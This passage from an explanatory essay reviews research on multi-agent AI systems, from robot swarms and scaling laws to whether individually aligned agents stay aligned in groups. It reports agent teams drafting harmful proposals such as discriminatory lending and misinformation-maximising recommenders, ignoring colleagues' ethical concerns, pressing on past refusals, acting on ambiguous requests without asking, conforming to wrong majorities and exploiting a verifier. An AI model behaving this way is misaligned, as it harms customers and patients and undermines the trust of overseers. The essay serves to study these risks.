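Werfel and colleagues prove that any number of robots following these rules will complete the structure correctly. They rule out deadlock by contradiction. If building stopped too early, every unfinished stack would be waiting for a neighbouring one. But the directions contain no loops, so any chain of waiting stacks must end at one where a robot is allowed to add a brick, which means building could not have stopped. The team demonstrated the system with three real robots and 48 bricks. According to the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, a robot that breaks down does not hold up the others.

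The hardness theorems still hold, but Werfel and colleagues avoided them by setting weaker requirements. They wanted a correct structure, but not the fastest way to build it. They also accepted that these robots cannot build some structures, and the compiler reports when no valid map exists. Its search can take exponential time in the worst case, though it seems to be much faster for typical structures. The one-way directions and the climbing limit keep the number of possible situations small enough for a proof to cover. No comparable proof exists for six language-model agents with a message board, because nobody can list everything such an agent might do after reading a post.

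### Searching for a swarm's rules

Many tasks for robot swarms cannot be specified geometrically, as a brick structure can. Researchers in automatic design therefore write a score for the swarm as a whole and use a program to search for control software that scores highly in simulation. The well-known method AutoMoDe assembles this software from ready-made behaviours and conditions for switching between them, which makes the search smaller and the result easier to read than a neural network. Automatic design relies on testing rather than proof, so its results are only as good as the simulator and the score. Software that fits the simulated robots too closely may fail on real ones, for example when their wheels are worn.

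Recent work widens the search or speeds it up. *SwarmCoDe* (2026) extends it to co-design, which optimises the robots' hardware along with their behaviour, for swarms that contain several kinds of robot. In *GenSwarm* (2025), language models write the control code for a group of robots. *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025) does this during the mission, so that a swarm can receive new code as it operates. In *Auto-HSI* (2026), a language model writes code on demand so that each human operator can control a swarm in the way that suits them.

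A language model can suggest local rules for a task described in ordinary words, which older search methods could not do. The program it writes is still a guess at which rules will produce the desired collective outcome, and someone has to run it to find out whether it works. Being able to generate such guesses quickly and easily helps a lot when a run is short and failure is harmless, but much less when the only realistic test is to deploy the agents with customers.

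Other researchers start from behaviour instead of a written score. *How Swarms Differ* (2026) cites one project that extracts readable control rules from videos of a swarm, and another that learns them only from the changes a swarm makes to its environment. It also cites inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person demonstrates what they want and an algorithm infers a score that would explain the demonstration. This helps people who can recognise the right arrangement of robots but cannot express it as a formula, although they still have to know what they want well enough to demonstrate it.

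### How much people fix in advance

Whether a collective outcome can be specified in advance depends on how much of the task people are trying to fix.

Sometimes designers specify both the goal and the local rules, as Werfel and colleagues did. Their robots place bricks in a different order from run to run but build the same structure. Compilers and proofs can work for such systems, and so can exhaustive testing if the system is small. People who favour bounded systems would like as much of AI as possible to work this way. However, somebody has to understand the task well enough to divide it up, and the theorems give good reason to think that no general method will ever do this for every task.

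In other tasks, people specify the goal with a verifier or a score, but not how to reach it. EinsteinArena, swarm design by simulation and training with difference rewards all work this way. Nobody has to solve the inverse problem beforehand, because the agents or the search program solve it by trial and error and the verifier checks the results. The agents' methods can be surprising. However, the verifier can accept an outcome people did not want, like the 132 visitors on one night, or agents can find a flaw in it, as a swarm of 100 agents did with a verifier for mathematics. Rules and markets mostly work this way too, with prices and fines in place of G. They are harder to design, since a market has no single verifier and its participants want different things.

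The remaining possibility is to leave the goal open and hope the group produces something valuable that nobody thought to ask for. Mala's agent societies are an attempt at this, and Station comes close when its agents choose their own research directions. None of the methods above applies directly, because each starts from a goal that someone has written down or can at least demonstrate.

A designer can still specify part of the outcome. Werfel and colleagues also had their robots build structures whose final shape nobody chose. In one version, the user sets the length of a main path, the spacing of the side paths and the probability that a side path stops growing at each step, and the rest is random. In another, small towers, forts and staircases appear at the ends of the side paths in an arrangement that differs every time. In both versions, robots never get stuck and side paths never run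 into each other. A designer can therefore prove limits on how a system varies even when nobody has specified the result. Such limits are probably the most a designer can hope to prove about an open-ended system, and they do not guarantee that the result will be useful. These robots were also choosing from options that people had written.

### Why "useful and surprising" is hard to write as G

A designer cannot deal with the open case just by writing a G that rewards useful surprises, because the value may lie in a result nobody had in mind. A surprising route to a known goal causes no difficulty, since the designer scores only the result. But suppose the firm scores its six agents on how quickly the website loads, and one of them notices from the logs that most evening visitors are only looking for the firm's phone number, which is hidden three pages deep. That observation may be worth more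 to the firm than a faster website, but it does not raise their score. The firm could add a term for "useful observations about visitors", but only after somebody had thought of that category.

Surprise is also difficult to score because it depends on what people have already seen, so the same behaviour would score lower once it was familiar. A program can keep an archive of past behaviour and reward whatever differs from it, but someone has to decide which differences count. If every difference counts, random noise gets the highest scores because it never repeats itself. If only differences in speed and spacing count, for example, the program will miss a swarm whose robots do something new and useful at the usual speed and spacing.

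Adding a term for usefulness does not remove the difficulty. Agents that optimise hard for both novelty and usefulness will look for behaviour that the formula rates as highly useful and that is unlike anything in the archive. Nobody has checked whether the formula is right for such behaviour. Some of what the agents find will be real discoveries, and the rest will score highly only because the formula is wrong.

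People often recognise value they cannot define, so a computer could learn G from their judgements. Altmann and colleagues suggest using human feedback in this way to find the blind spots in local specifications. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) cites work in which robotics researchers used it to search for new swarm behaviours. Human feedback helps most when people can judge hundreds of results at a glance, and less when a group of agents produces results that take a month to appear and need a specialist to assess. A learned score is also less reliable for surprising results, because they are by definition unlike those people have already judged. People can update the score after each surprise, but only after judging the surprise themselves.

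## Whether groups of agents achieve more than their members

A group of agents costs more to run than a single agent, so its designer expects it to achieve something that no member could achieve alone. Sceptics think that much of what people call emergent problem-solving is just the result of extra computation. Suppose an agent solves 60% of problems, and five copies of it work separately. If their errors are independent, then for 99% of the problems at least one copy will have the right answer, and a verifier could pick it out. Without a verifier, the copies could vote, and the majority would be right 68% of the time. Both figures are better than 60% although the copies never communicated, and a single agent that made five separate attempts would do just as well.

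A fair comparison gives the single agent as much computation as the whole group. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier studies for often comparing systems with different prompts, tools or budgets. They cite Smit and colleagues, who found that agents debating a question did not reliably beat self-consistency, where one model answers the question several times and the most common answer is used. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that groups help less as the underlying models improve.

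Adding agents can make the result worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight agents discuss exam questions for three rounds. All the agents ran on the same model, and each read everything the others had written. Adding agents did not help groups running on small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With models about ten times as large, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as agents were added, with the sharpest falls in logical subjects.

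To check whether the agents had just lost track of a long conversation, Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with filler text. One of the larger models still scored 61% on abstract algebra with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. They conclude that coordination overhead causes the decline, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Each subject had 17 questions, which the researchers ran three times, so the fall between four agents and eight is a difference of four answers out of 51.

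### How many agents a group is worth

Thirty agents that always give the same answer are hardly more informative than one. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) expresses this idea as a law with two parameters. The law is named after Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling on a rope each pull less hard as the group grows.

Let N be the number of agents and ρ the correlation between their answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. A standard correction from survey statistics then gives the number of independent agents that the group is worth:

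N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that the correlation depends on the size of the group as ρ = cN^(−β). Dividing N_eff by N gives R(N), the fraction of an independent agent that each member is worth:

R(N) = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The parameter c sets the general level of correlation, and β sets how quickly the correlation falls as agents join. If β is 0, the group is worth at most 1/c agents, whatever its size. If β is between 0 and 1, the group's worth keeps growing, but more slowly than its size. If β is 1 or more, its worth grows in proportion to its size.

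For example, the researchers gave hard arithmetic word problems to agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When each agent read all the others' answers and revised its own, c was 0.57 and β was close to 0. Five debating agents were therefore worth 5 / (1 + 0.57 × 4), or about 1.5 independent ones. When each agent answered once without seeing the others' work, c was 0.43 and β was 0.25. Putting these values into the formula gives:

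| Agents | Worth if they debate | Worth if they stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 6.9 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 30 agents. Within that range, the law fitted to groups of up to five agents predicted the worth of groups of up to 30 with an average error of at most 12%. A designer could therefore run a small pilot before paying for a large group. Of the changes tested, only mixing models from different families lowered c and avoided the ceiling, which supports the case for diversity made by advocates of open interaction.

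However, the table makes separation look more useful than it is, because it measures how varied the answers are, not how good they are. If thirty agents all reach the right answer, the formula counts them as one agent, even though the group succeeded. On the word problems, debating agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one more often than the reverse. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how strongly the agents' mistakes coincided, and by that measure groups of separate agents reached a limit too.

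The paper's placebo test gives the sceptics more direct support. In one version, agents revised their answers after reading what their peers had written. In another, each agent saw only its own earlier answer, and in a third it saw answers to unrelated questions. Revising without peers' answers raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and debate came within 3 points of that. Among copies of one model, then, most of the gain people credit to debate came from a second attempt. The experiments mostly used small models that answered questions without tools, so they don't show what happens when agents have to act.

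### A test for synergy

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether agents are working together. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looks for synergy, which is information about a group's future that is available only when its members are considered together.

Here is a small example. Two agents each choose "high" or "low" with equal probability, and the group's next result depends on whether their choices differ:

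| Agent A | Agent B | Group's next result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Down |
| High | Low | Up |
| Low | High | Up |
| Low | Low | Down |

Someone who sees only A's choice, or only B's, learns nothing about the next result, since "up" and "down" remain equally likely. Someone who sees both choices knows the result for certain and gains one bit of information, all of it synergy. If the agents instead always made the same choice and the next result copied it, either choice alone would reveal the result, so the information would be redundant.

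Riedl's starting point is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Time-delayed mutual information compares what agents do in one round with what happens in the next. For a pair of agents i and j, Riedl divides it into four parts:

I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; T) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S

Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the two agents' current guesses, and T is what they both do in the next round. Uᵢ is the information that only agent i provides, Uⱼ is the information that only agent j provides, R is the information that either provides, and S is the synergy. Riedl calculates S for every pair in a group and takes the median.

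A second test uses V, the error of the group as a whole. It asks whether the current error predicts the next one better than the agents' separate guesses do:

S_macro = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁), summed over all agents k

A positive value indicates synergy, but a negative one does not rule it out. If ten agents all carry the same bit of information, the formula subtracts that bit ten times, which can hide any synergy the group has.

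Synergy estimates from short games are too high. Riedl therefore shuffles the data to break the links between agents or between rounds, repeats the calculation, and counts only the synergy in the real data that exceeds the shuffled result.

He applied the tests to a guessing game. In each round, ten agents each name a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see each other's guesses or know how many agents there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" by lowering their guesses by 5, the total drops by 50 and probably falls below the target. To hit the target, some agents have to keep their guesses the same while others adjust.

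Riedl ran 200 groups of agents on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 under each of three prompts. The first contained only the instructions for the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. The third combined personas with an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The results were as follows:

- Groups under all three prompts showed some synergy, but the evidence comes from pooling many groups. On the test that uses the group's error, about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual 5% threshold individually, which is fewer than chance alone would produce. The pooled result was clearest for the groups with plain instructions, so synergy by itself is no sign of good teamwork.
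- Personas made agents behave more consistently differently from one another, and the instruction to think about others strengthened this further.
- Only under the third prompt did the guesses of three agents, taken together, help to predict the group's next error. Even then, three agents predicted it no better than the most informative pair among them. Riedl's explanation is that agents who see only feedback on the total settle into a shared way of responding to it.
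- Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups that had more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl takes this to mean that members have to agree on the goal and still contribute different things.

Three other models gave similar results, while groups running on the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. According to the paper's abstract, prompts can turn "mere aggregates" into "higher-order collectives". That is a strong description, given that these groups won no more often than the others. The experiment does show that one line in a prompt can change how agents coordinate.

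Riedl's experiment does not show that groups beat single agents, and Riedl does not claim that it does. The game is hard only because ten agents have to play it without communicating. An agent playing alone could halve the range with every guess and find any number up to 1,000 within ten rounds.

### Five designs on six kinds of work

For evidence about useful work, the comparison by Kim and colleagues is more informative. They gave every system the same tools and prompts and the same limit on its total number of steps, so a group had to divide among its members what a single agent could use alone. They compared five designs:

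- A single agent.
- Independent agents, whose answers a program joins together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- A centralised group, in which an orchestrator also checks the results.
- A decentralised group, in which all agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between the other agents.

The researchers ran each design on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used six benchmarks, all requiring many steps. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations instead of 270. The table shows the change in the average success rate when a group replaced a single agent.

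| Benchmark | Work | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research by a junior financial analyst | +57% to +80.8% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many websites | −35% to +9.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Computer administration by typed commands | +2% for independent agents, −19% for centralised groups |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | −15% to −2% |
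| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

On the finance tasks, success rose from 34.9% for single agents to 63.1% for centralised groups, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, it fell from 56.8% for single agents to 17.0% for independent agents, a relative loss of 70%.

Records of the runs suggest why. When researching a company merger, several agents can look into news, official filings and financial figures at the same time. Making a diorite wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the six blocks and craft the wall. In a centralised group, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The third could have immediately found out everything the first two contributed, and the messages between them used up part of the budget.

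Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task's cases. A strong single agent leaves less to improve, while the overhead of coordination remains. There were exceptions on both sides of this threshold. On Workbench, single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, but decentralised groups did slightly better, at 66.4%. On BrowseComp-Plus, single agents succeeded only 31.8% of the time, yet groups of independent agents did much worse. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of the single agent's score from that of the kind of task.

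It is easy to misread the paper's best-known figures, which concern "error amplification". The authors define this in two ways. The task-level factor is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

A_task = E_group / E_single

The groups' failure rate was about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. If a single agent fails on 40% of tasks, a factor of 1.2 means that the group fails on 48%. The trace-level factor measures the extra computational work caused by failures of coordination between agents. Kim and colleagues estimate it from the tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) in the records of each run. It was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for groups with central coordination. Because this factor measures extra work, the figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often.

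The paper attributes the lower figure to the orchestrator, which can catch a mistake before it enters the final answer. Independent agents never communicate, so one agent's mistake cannot mislead another, but their answers are never compared either. This design is therefore weaker than the five voting copies that sceptics have in mind, and adding a vote might have narrowed the gap. Results also vary widely around the task-level averages. Calculated from the success rates above, the factor is 0.57 for centralised groups on finance, a large reduction in failures, and 1.92 for independent agents on PlanCraft.

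The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the language model's ability, the task's features and measures of coordination. Its cross-validated R² was 0.373, so it explained about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. It was better at ranking designs, and it picked the best design in 87% of new cases. A designer can use it to choose between designs, but not to forecast how well the chosen one will work. The two programming benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration, so a single task changes the score by five percentage points.

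### When no agent holds all the pieces

In Kim and colleagues' study, the single agents had every tool they needed. In practice, tools and information often belong to different people, who may be unable or unwilling to hand them over. A group of agents can then do things that no member can do alone, provided the agents can find each other.

Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026), in *DecArena*, tested this in networks of 10 to 1,000 agents. Each tool belonged to exactly one agent, and agents could see only their own tools and their immediate neighbours. A task gave one agent a short piece of text and the names of the tools to apply to it, up to five in the hardest tasks. The agent had to get a request to each tool's owner through a chain of neighbours and pass the result on to the next tool. Every tool scrambled its input with a secret key, so agents could not guess the result. (The benchmark's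 collection has more than 100,000 tools, but each test network contained only 372.)

The researchers compared several ways of passing on requests. In the simplest, each agent decided from what it could see at that moment. In a broadcast, every agent forwarded requests to all its neighbours. The researchers' own method, GraphHarness, starts with a warm-up in which neighbours repeatedly exchange notes about which tools they can reach. Each agent then remembers which neighbours fulfilled requests. The table gives the share of tasks the agents completed with two of the models.

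| Method | Qwen3.8 27B | Muse Glimmer 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding from the current view | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| Broadcast | 40.6% | 72.8% |
| GraphHarness | 53.7% | 38.9% |

Telling the Qwen agents to seek and give help more actively raised their success only from 5.2% to 7.8%. They were apparently willing to cooperate but did not know where to send their requests. GraphHarness, which Cheng and colleagues present as the stronger method, did outperform broadcasting with Qwen3.8 27B, and it searched the network more efficiently. But their detailed results show that broadcasting completed roughly twice as many tasks as GraphHarness with Muse Glimmer and with two Gemma models from Google. The drawback of broadcasting is that it produces a very large number of messages, which would become expensive in a large network.

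The network was also fragile. One agent that deliberately forwarded requests to the least promising neighbour cut GraphHarness's success rate from 53.7% to 22.5%, and three such agents cut it to 3.2%. The tasks are artificial, with no ambiguous requests or failing tools, so tasks in real networks would probably be harder.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a version of the problem in which information, rather than tools, is scattered among the agents. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Suppose four agents are choosing between two hosting companies, A and B, for the slow website. All four know B's two advantages. A has four advantages, but each agent knows a different one. Every agent therefore sees two points for B and one for A, although the full count is four to two in A's favour. The group chooses correctly only if its members mention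 what they alone know and the others give it enough weight.

In the experiment, groups of four agents discussed choices of this kind, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 discussions for each model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose it between 17% and 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

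The Mythos 5 groups did better than their members would probably have done separately, since each member's own facts favoured the wrong choice. They still did worse than one agent with all the facts, so the owners should pool their information if they can, and a group makes sense when they can't.

### Bug hunts and a bad game

Anthropic also tried larger groups on practical work. In one experiment, 45 agents searched for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. They all had the same prompt, could use a shared forum, and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. For comparison, the researchers assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code. All the agents in this comparison ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

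The coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinating agents therefore found about ten per million tokens, compared with about three for the independent agents. However, roughly half of the 266 were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to work. Counting only vulnerabilities in the core directories, the coordinating agents found about five per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable there.

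Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up with both methods. The coordinating agents missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, so a firm might do best to use both methods. The coordinating agents also showed the kind of emergent behaviour that designers hope for. They built tools for themselves and came to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability, without an orchestrator assigning these roles.

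It is less clear how much coordination contributed, because the coordinating agents could both talk to each other and search wherever they liked. A third group of 45 agents, free to search anywhere but without a forum, would have separated the two effects. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a coordinating group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

In software development, one programmer's change can break another's work, whereas an agent that misses a vulnerability does not spoil anyone else's search. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Some groups were free to form their own teams, some had a list of teams to form, and some had one agent as chief executive. These structures made little difference. Every version of the game was bad, with an incomprehensible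 interface and a pace unsuited to human players.

The models differed in how they worked together. Programmers on a shared project submit changes as pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them into the common code. Groups of 80 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and merged most of their changes.

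Merging is a sign of coordination and does not make a good game. Anthropic reports no game by a single agent for comparison, so the experiment leaves open whether a group was any use for this task. (The study also found conformity, collusion and conflict among agents, which matter more for the safety of groups than for their performance.)

### Where the gain appears

Groups are most likely to beat a single agent with the same budget when a task splits into parts that can be done in parallel and someone can check or combine the results. Kim and colleagues' finance tasks are the clearest measured case. Vulnerability search and the problems on which EinsteinArena's agents set records also have this structure. However, neither project ran the control needed to show that interaction between agents caused the gain. When each step depends on the one before, as in PlanCraft, dividing the work mostly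 adds messages.

The slow website falls in between. Six agents can test the database, the network and the scripts at the same time. But suppose the site slows down only when the evening backup coincides with a burst of visitors. One agent may know about the backup and another about the visitors, and the group will find the cause only if one of them combines the two facts. The hidden-profile results suggest that most of the models Anthropic tested could easily fail to do this.

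Better models solve more tasks alone, which leaves less for a group to add if the 45% threshold holds even roughly. But they may also cooperate better, as Mythos 5 did in the hidden-profile discussions and Sonnet 5 did with shared code. Small models have mostly gained little from working in groups, both in Riedl's game and in Li and colleagues' discussions. For tasks that one agent can finish comfortably, improvement in single agents will probably matter more than improvement in cooperation. Cooperation may matter more for a project too large for any one agent, such as a big piece of software, but nobody has yet compared the two on the same budget with the newest models.

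The firm can run a small test on its own problem that compares the six agents using the message board, the same six without it (the control that EinsteinArena lacked), and one strong agent that gets the whole budget. If the six agents do no better with the board, the firm can leave it out and avoid the risks of agents influencing each other.

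## Whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group

Before the firm puts six agents to work on its website, it will probably test one on its own. If that agent refuses improper requests, reports its results honestly and leaves other people's files alone, the firm may well assume that six copies will do the same. This presumes that safety composes, meaning that a group is safe whenever each of its members is safe.

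Some limits on individual agents, such as having no access to the payment system, also apply to the group. But well-behaved agents don't always make a well-behaved group, as a formal counterexample already shows. Designers need to know how often real agents that behave well individually misbehave as a group, and why.

An agent may behave worse in a group than it did when tested alone, because colleagues, roles and messages put it in situations that the test left out. Better training of single agents can help with this. It helps much less when every agent behaves exactly as it did alone and each action is reasonable, but the actions add up to something harmful.

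### One model, alone and in a team

The most direct test is to give the same job to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, did this with 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with good conduct. In ten of them, based on cases in which US federal agencies took action against companies, a client asks a consultancy for a proposal. One client is a regional bank that wants to grow and raise its margins, a goal that the mortgage lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks are to write a news recommender, which gets more views if it recommends false stories, and a program that picks hospital patients for sepsis treatment, which saves money if it picks fewer of them.

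In the consultancy, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed each other, and one of them wrote the proposal. The single agent also received a list of roles, and had to simulate the discussion before writing its proposal. Other language models then scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

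With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents for business value but 2.92 points lower for ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the ethics gap came from refusals, which counted as perfectly ethical, but it was still 2.27 points without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found those from single agents more ethical, giving them an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for teams.

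The run records suggest that dividing the work was partly to blame. Managers split each job into narrow parts, and any concern not written into one of them was lost. An agent assigned only financial projections produced them without considering how the proposal would affect people. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to these agents. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though its own program was more balanced.

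Teams also carried on without members that refused to take part. Suppose each of five agents independently refuses an improper request 80% of the time. If the team continues with whoever is left, it stops only when all five refuse, which happens 33% of the time. If a single refusal stopped the work, the team would go ahead only about once in 3,000 cases. A team can therefore be far less cautious or far more cautious than any one of its members, depending on how it handles refusals.

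The gap between teams and single agents also depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. On the news task it stayed at 0.142. Shen and colleagues found no comparable gap with the two OpenAI models they tested, but this is not very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5 Mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

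*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simpler case among its 15 scenarios. GPT-4o asked for clarification when a user sent it an ambiguous request directly, but never did so when it was the first agent in a travel-booking or share-trading pipeline. Instead, it picked one of the many towns called Springfield and passed the booking on, or turned an unspecified "trade" into an order to buy. Each version had only three runs, but the result was the same every time. The first agent saw the user's message itself, so other agents had not misled it. Its role in the pipeline was enough to change its behaviour, and a test of the model without that role would have missed the problem.

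### Shared habits that nobody prescribed

Teams like these have managers and a common goal. Groups can also form shared habits with neither, as Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which the journal *Science Advances* published in 2025. They had language-model agents play the naming game, an established way of studying how conventions form:

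1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a letter from a list, without knowing what the other will choose. The program shuffles the list every time, so that its order cannot favour a letter.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent keeps a record of its last five meetings, including both players' letters and the scores.

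The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a larger group. Even so, each group of 24 agents, choosing from ten letters, settled on a single letter, and so did groups of up to 200. The number of meetings each agent needed before its group agreed was about the same in larger and smaller groups.

The groups also developed preferences that their agents had not shown at first. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, a difference from half that chance could explain over 10,000 trials. But by their third meeting they chose M 56.3% of the time, and whole groups settled on M more often than on Q. Agents running on the other three models also showed no significant preference at first, but their groups showed a clear one.

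Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the preference to the agents' records. After a match, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a single mismatch it almost always switched to its partner's. The preference appeared after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had played Q against M and then M against Q went back to Q only 45% of the time. An agent with no preference between the letters would have gone back equally often in both cases.

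In a sense, then, single agents already had the bias in how they responded to particular histories. It seemed absent because the usual test gives an agent an empty memory. A tester could try all 16 possible histories for two letters and two meetings, but there are ten billion for ten letters and five meetings, so testing one agent thoroughly enough to predict the group soon becomes impractical.

A convention can also be easy to overturn. The researchers introduced committed agents, which always played one letter, into groups where every agent remembered only the other. In laboratory experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can change a group's convention. For groups of language-model agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest figure represents a single agent in groups of 48 running on Llama 3 70B. These groups had shorter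 memories than the others and a different time limit, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned a convention of using Q and switched to M without any committed agents.

The choice of a letter harms no one, but agents could settle in the same way on which suppliers to trust or which customers to answer last. One compromised agent might then be enough to change the group's habit. The others would follow by matching their partners, which is what made them well-behaved members of the group.

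### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions arose spontaneously. They point out that the game's code has agents narrow their word list to the last word that produced a match. This makes further matches on that word more likely, so Barrie and Törnberg consider it trivial that agents keep choosing it.

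Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is data leakage, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training. Language models were probably trained on the published research on coordination games, so the agents may be repeating its results instead of organising themselves, and an observer could not tell the difference. To check, they showed 14 models the rules ten times each and asked what the game resembled, what a player should do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

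In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers, Flint Ashery and colleagues, argue that the models thought they were playing a different game. They asked several models, five times each, whether they faced one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. If each model rigidly followed its own advice and kept its first successful letter, the group would also fail to agree, because different pairs succeed with different letters. A memorised outcome would not explain why a few committed agents can overturn a convention either. The researchers accept that leakage is a real problem, and suspect that it may rule out experiments with some other well-known games.

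Their reply is strongest on which letter the groups favour, because no published research predicts that M will beat Q. It is weaker on convergence, because agents that repeat a successful letter and copy their partner after a failure will tend to bring a group to agreement, wherever they learned to do this. But convergence is not guaranteed. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), a follow-up on networks of agents, has a separate category for word pairs on which a population never settles, even after 100,000 rounds.

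For safety, where the habit came from matters less than whether agents also show it when doing real tasks. An agent that coordinates because it recognises a textbook game might behave differently when choosing a supplier, and none of these experiments tests that.

### Following the majority

In the naming game, an agent sees only its partner's choice. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied agents that could see every other agent's choice. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw a list of the others' choices and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree.

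Let m be the group's average opinion, from −1 if everyone supports the second option to 1 if everyone supports the first. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option followed the same curve:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group supports the first option, so that m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 ignores the others and chooses the first option 50% of the time. That rises to 60% with β = 1 and 77% with β = 3. If β is 1 or less, the group stays divided. The group quickly reaches complete agreement if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

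For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The more capable models could generally agree in larger groups, though all of these models are about two years old.

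In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo warns that conformity alone could lead individually aligned agents into a stable but misaligned state. His experiment, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, shows that agents conform, but it could not show this harm because neither of the two options the agents chose between was better.

Huang and colleagues used questions with right and wrong answers. In one scenario, seven agents gathered popular reports of a false news story while three checked specialist sources. After five rounds, the agent that summed up the evidence declared the story true in six of ten runs. In another scenario, a moderator had to choose between two fixes for a faulty phone after hearing from engineers, who were right, and analysts, who were wrong. When the moderator initially disagreed with the majority, it usually switched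 to the majority's view. It switched to the correct fix in 75% of runs when engineers were the majority, and to the wrong one in every run when analysts were. Following the majority is therefore not a fault in itself, since it helped when the majority was right.

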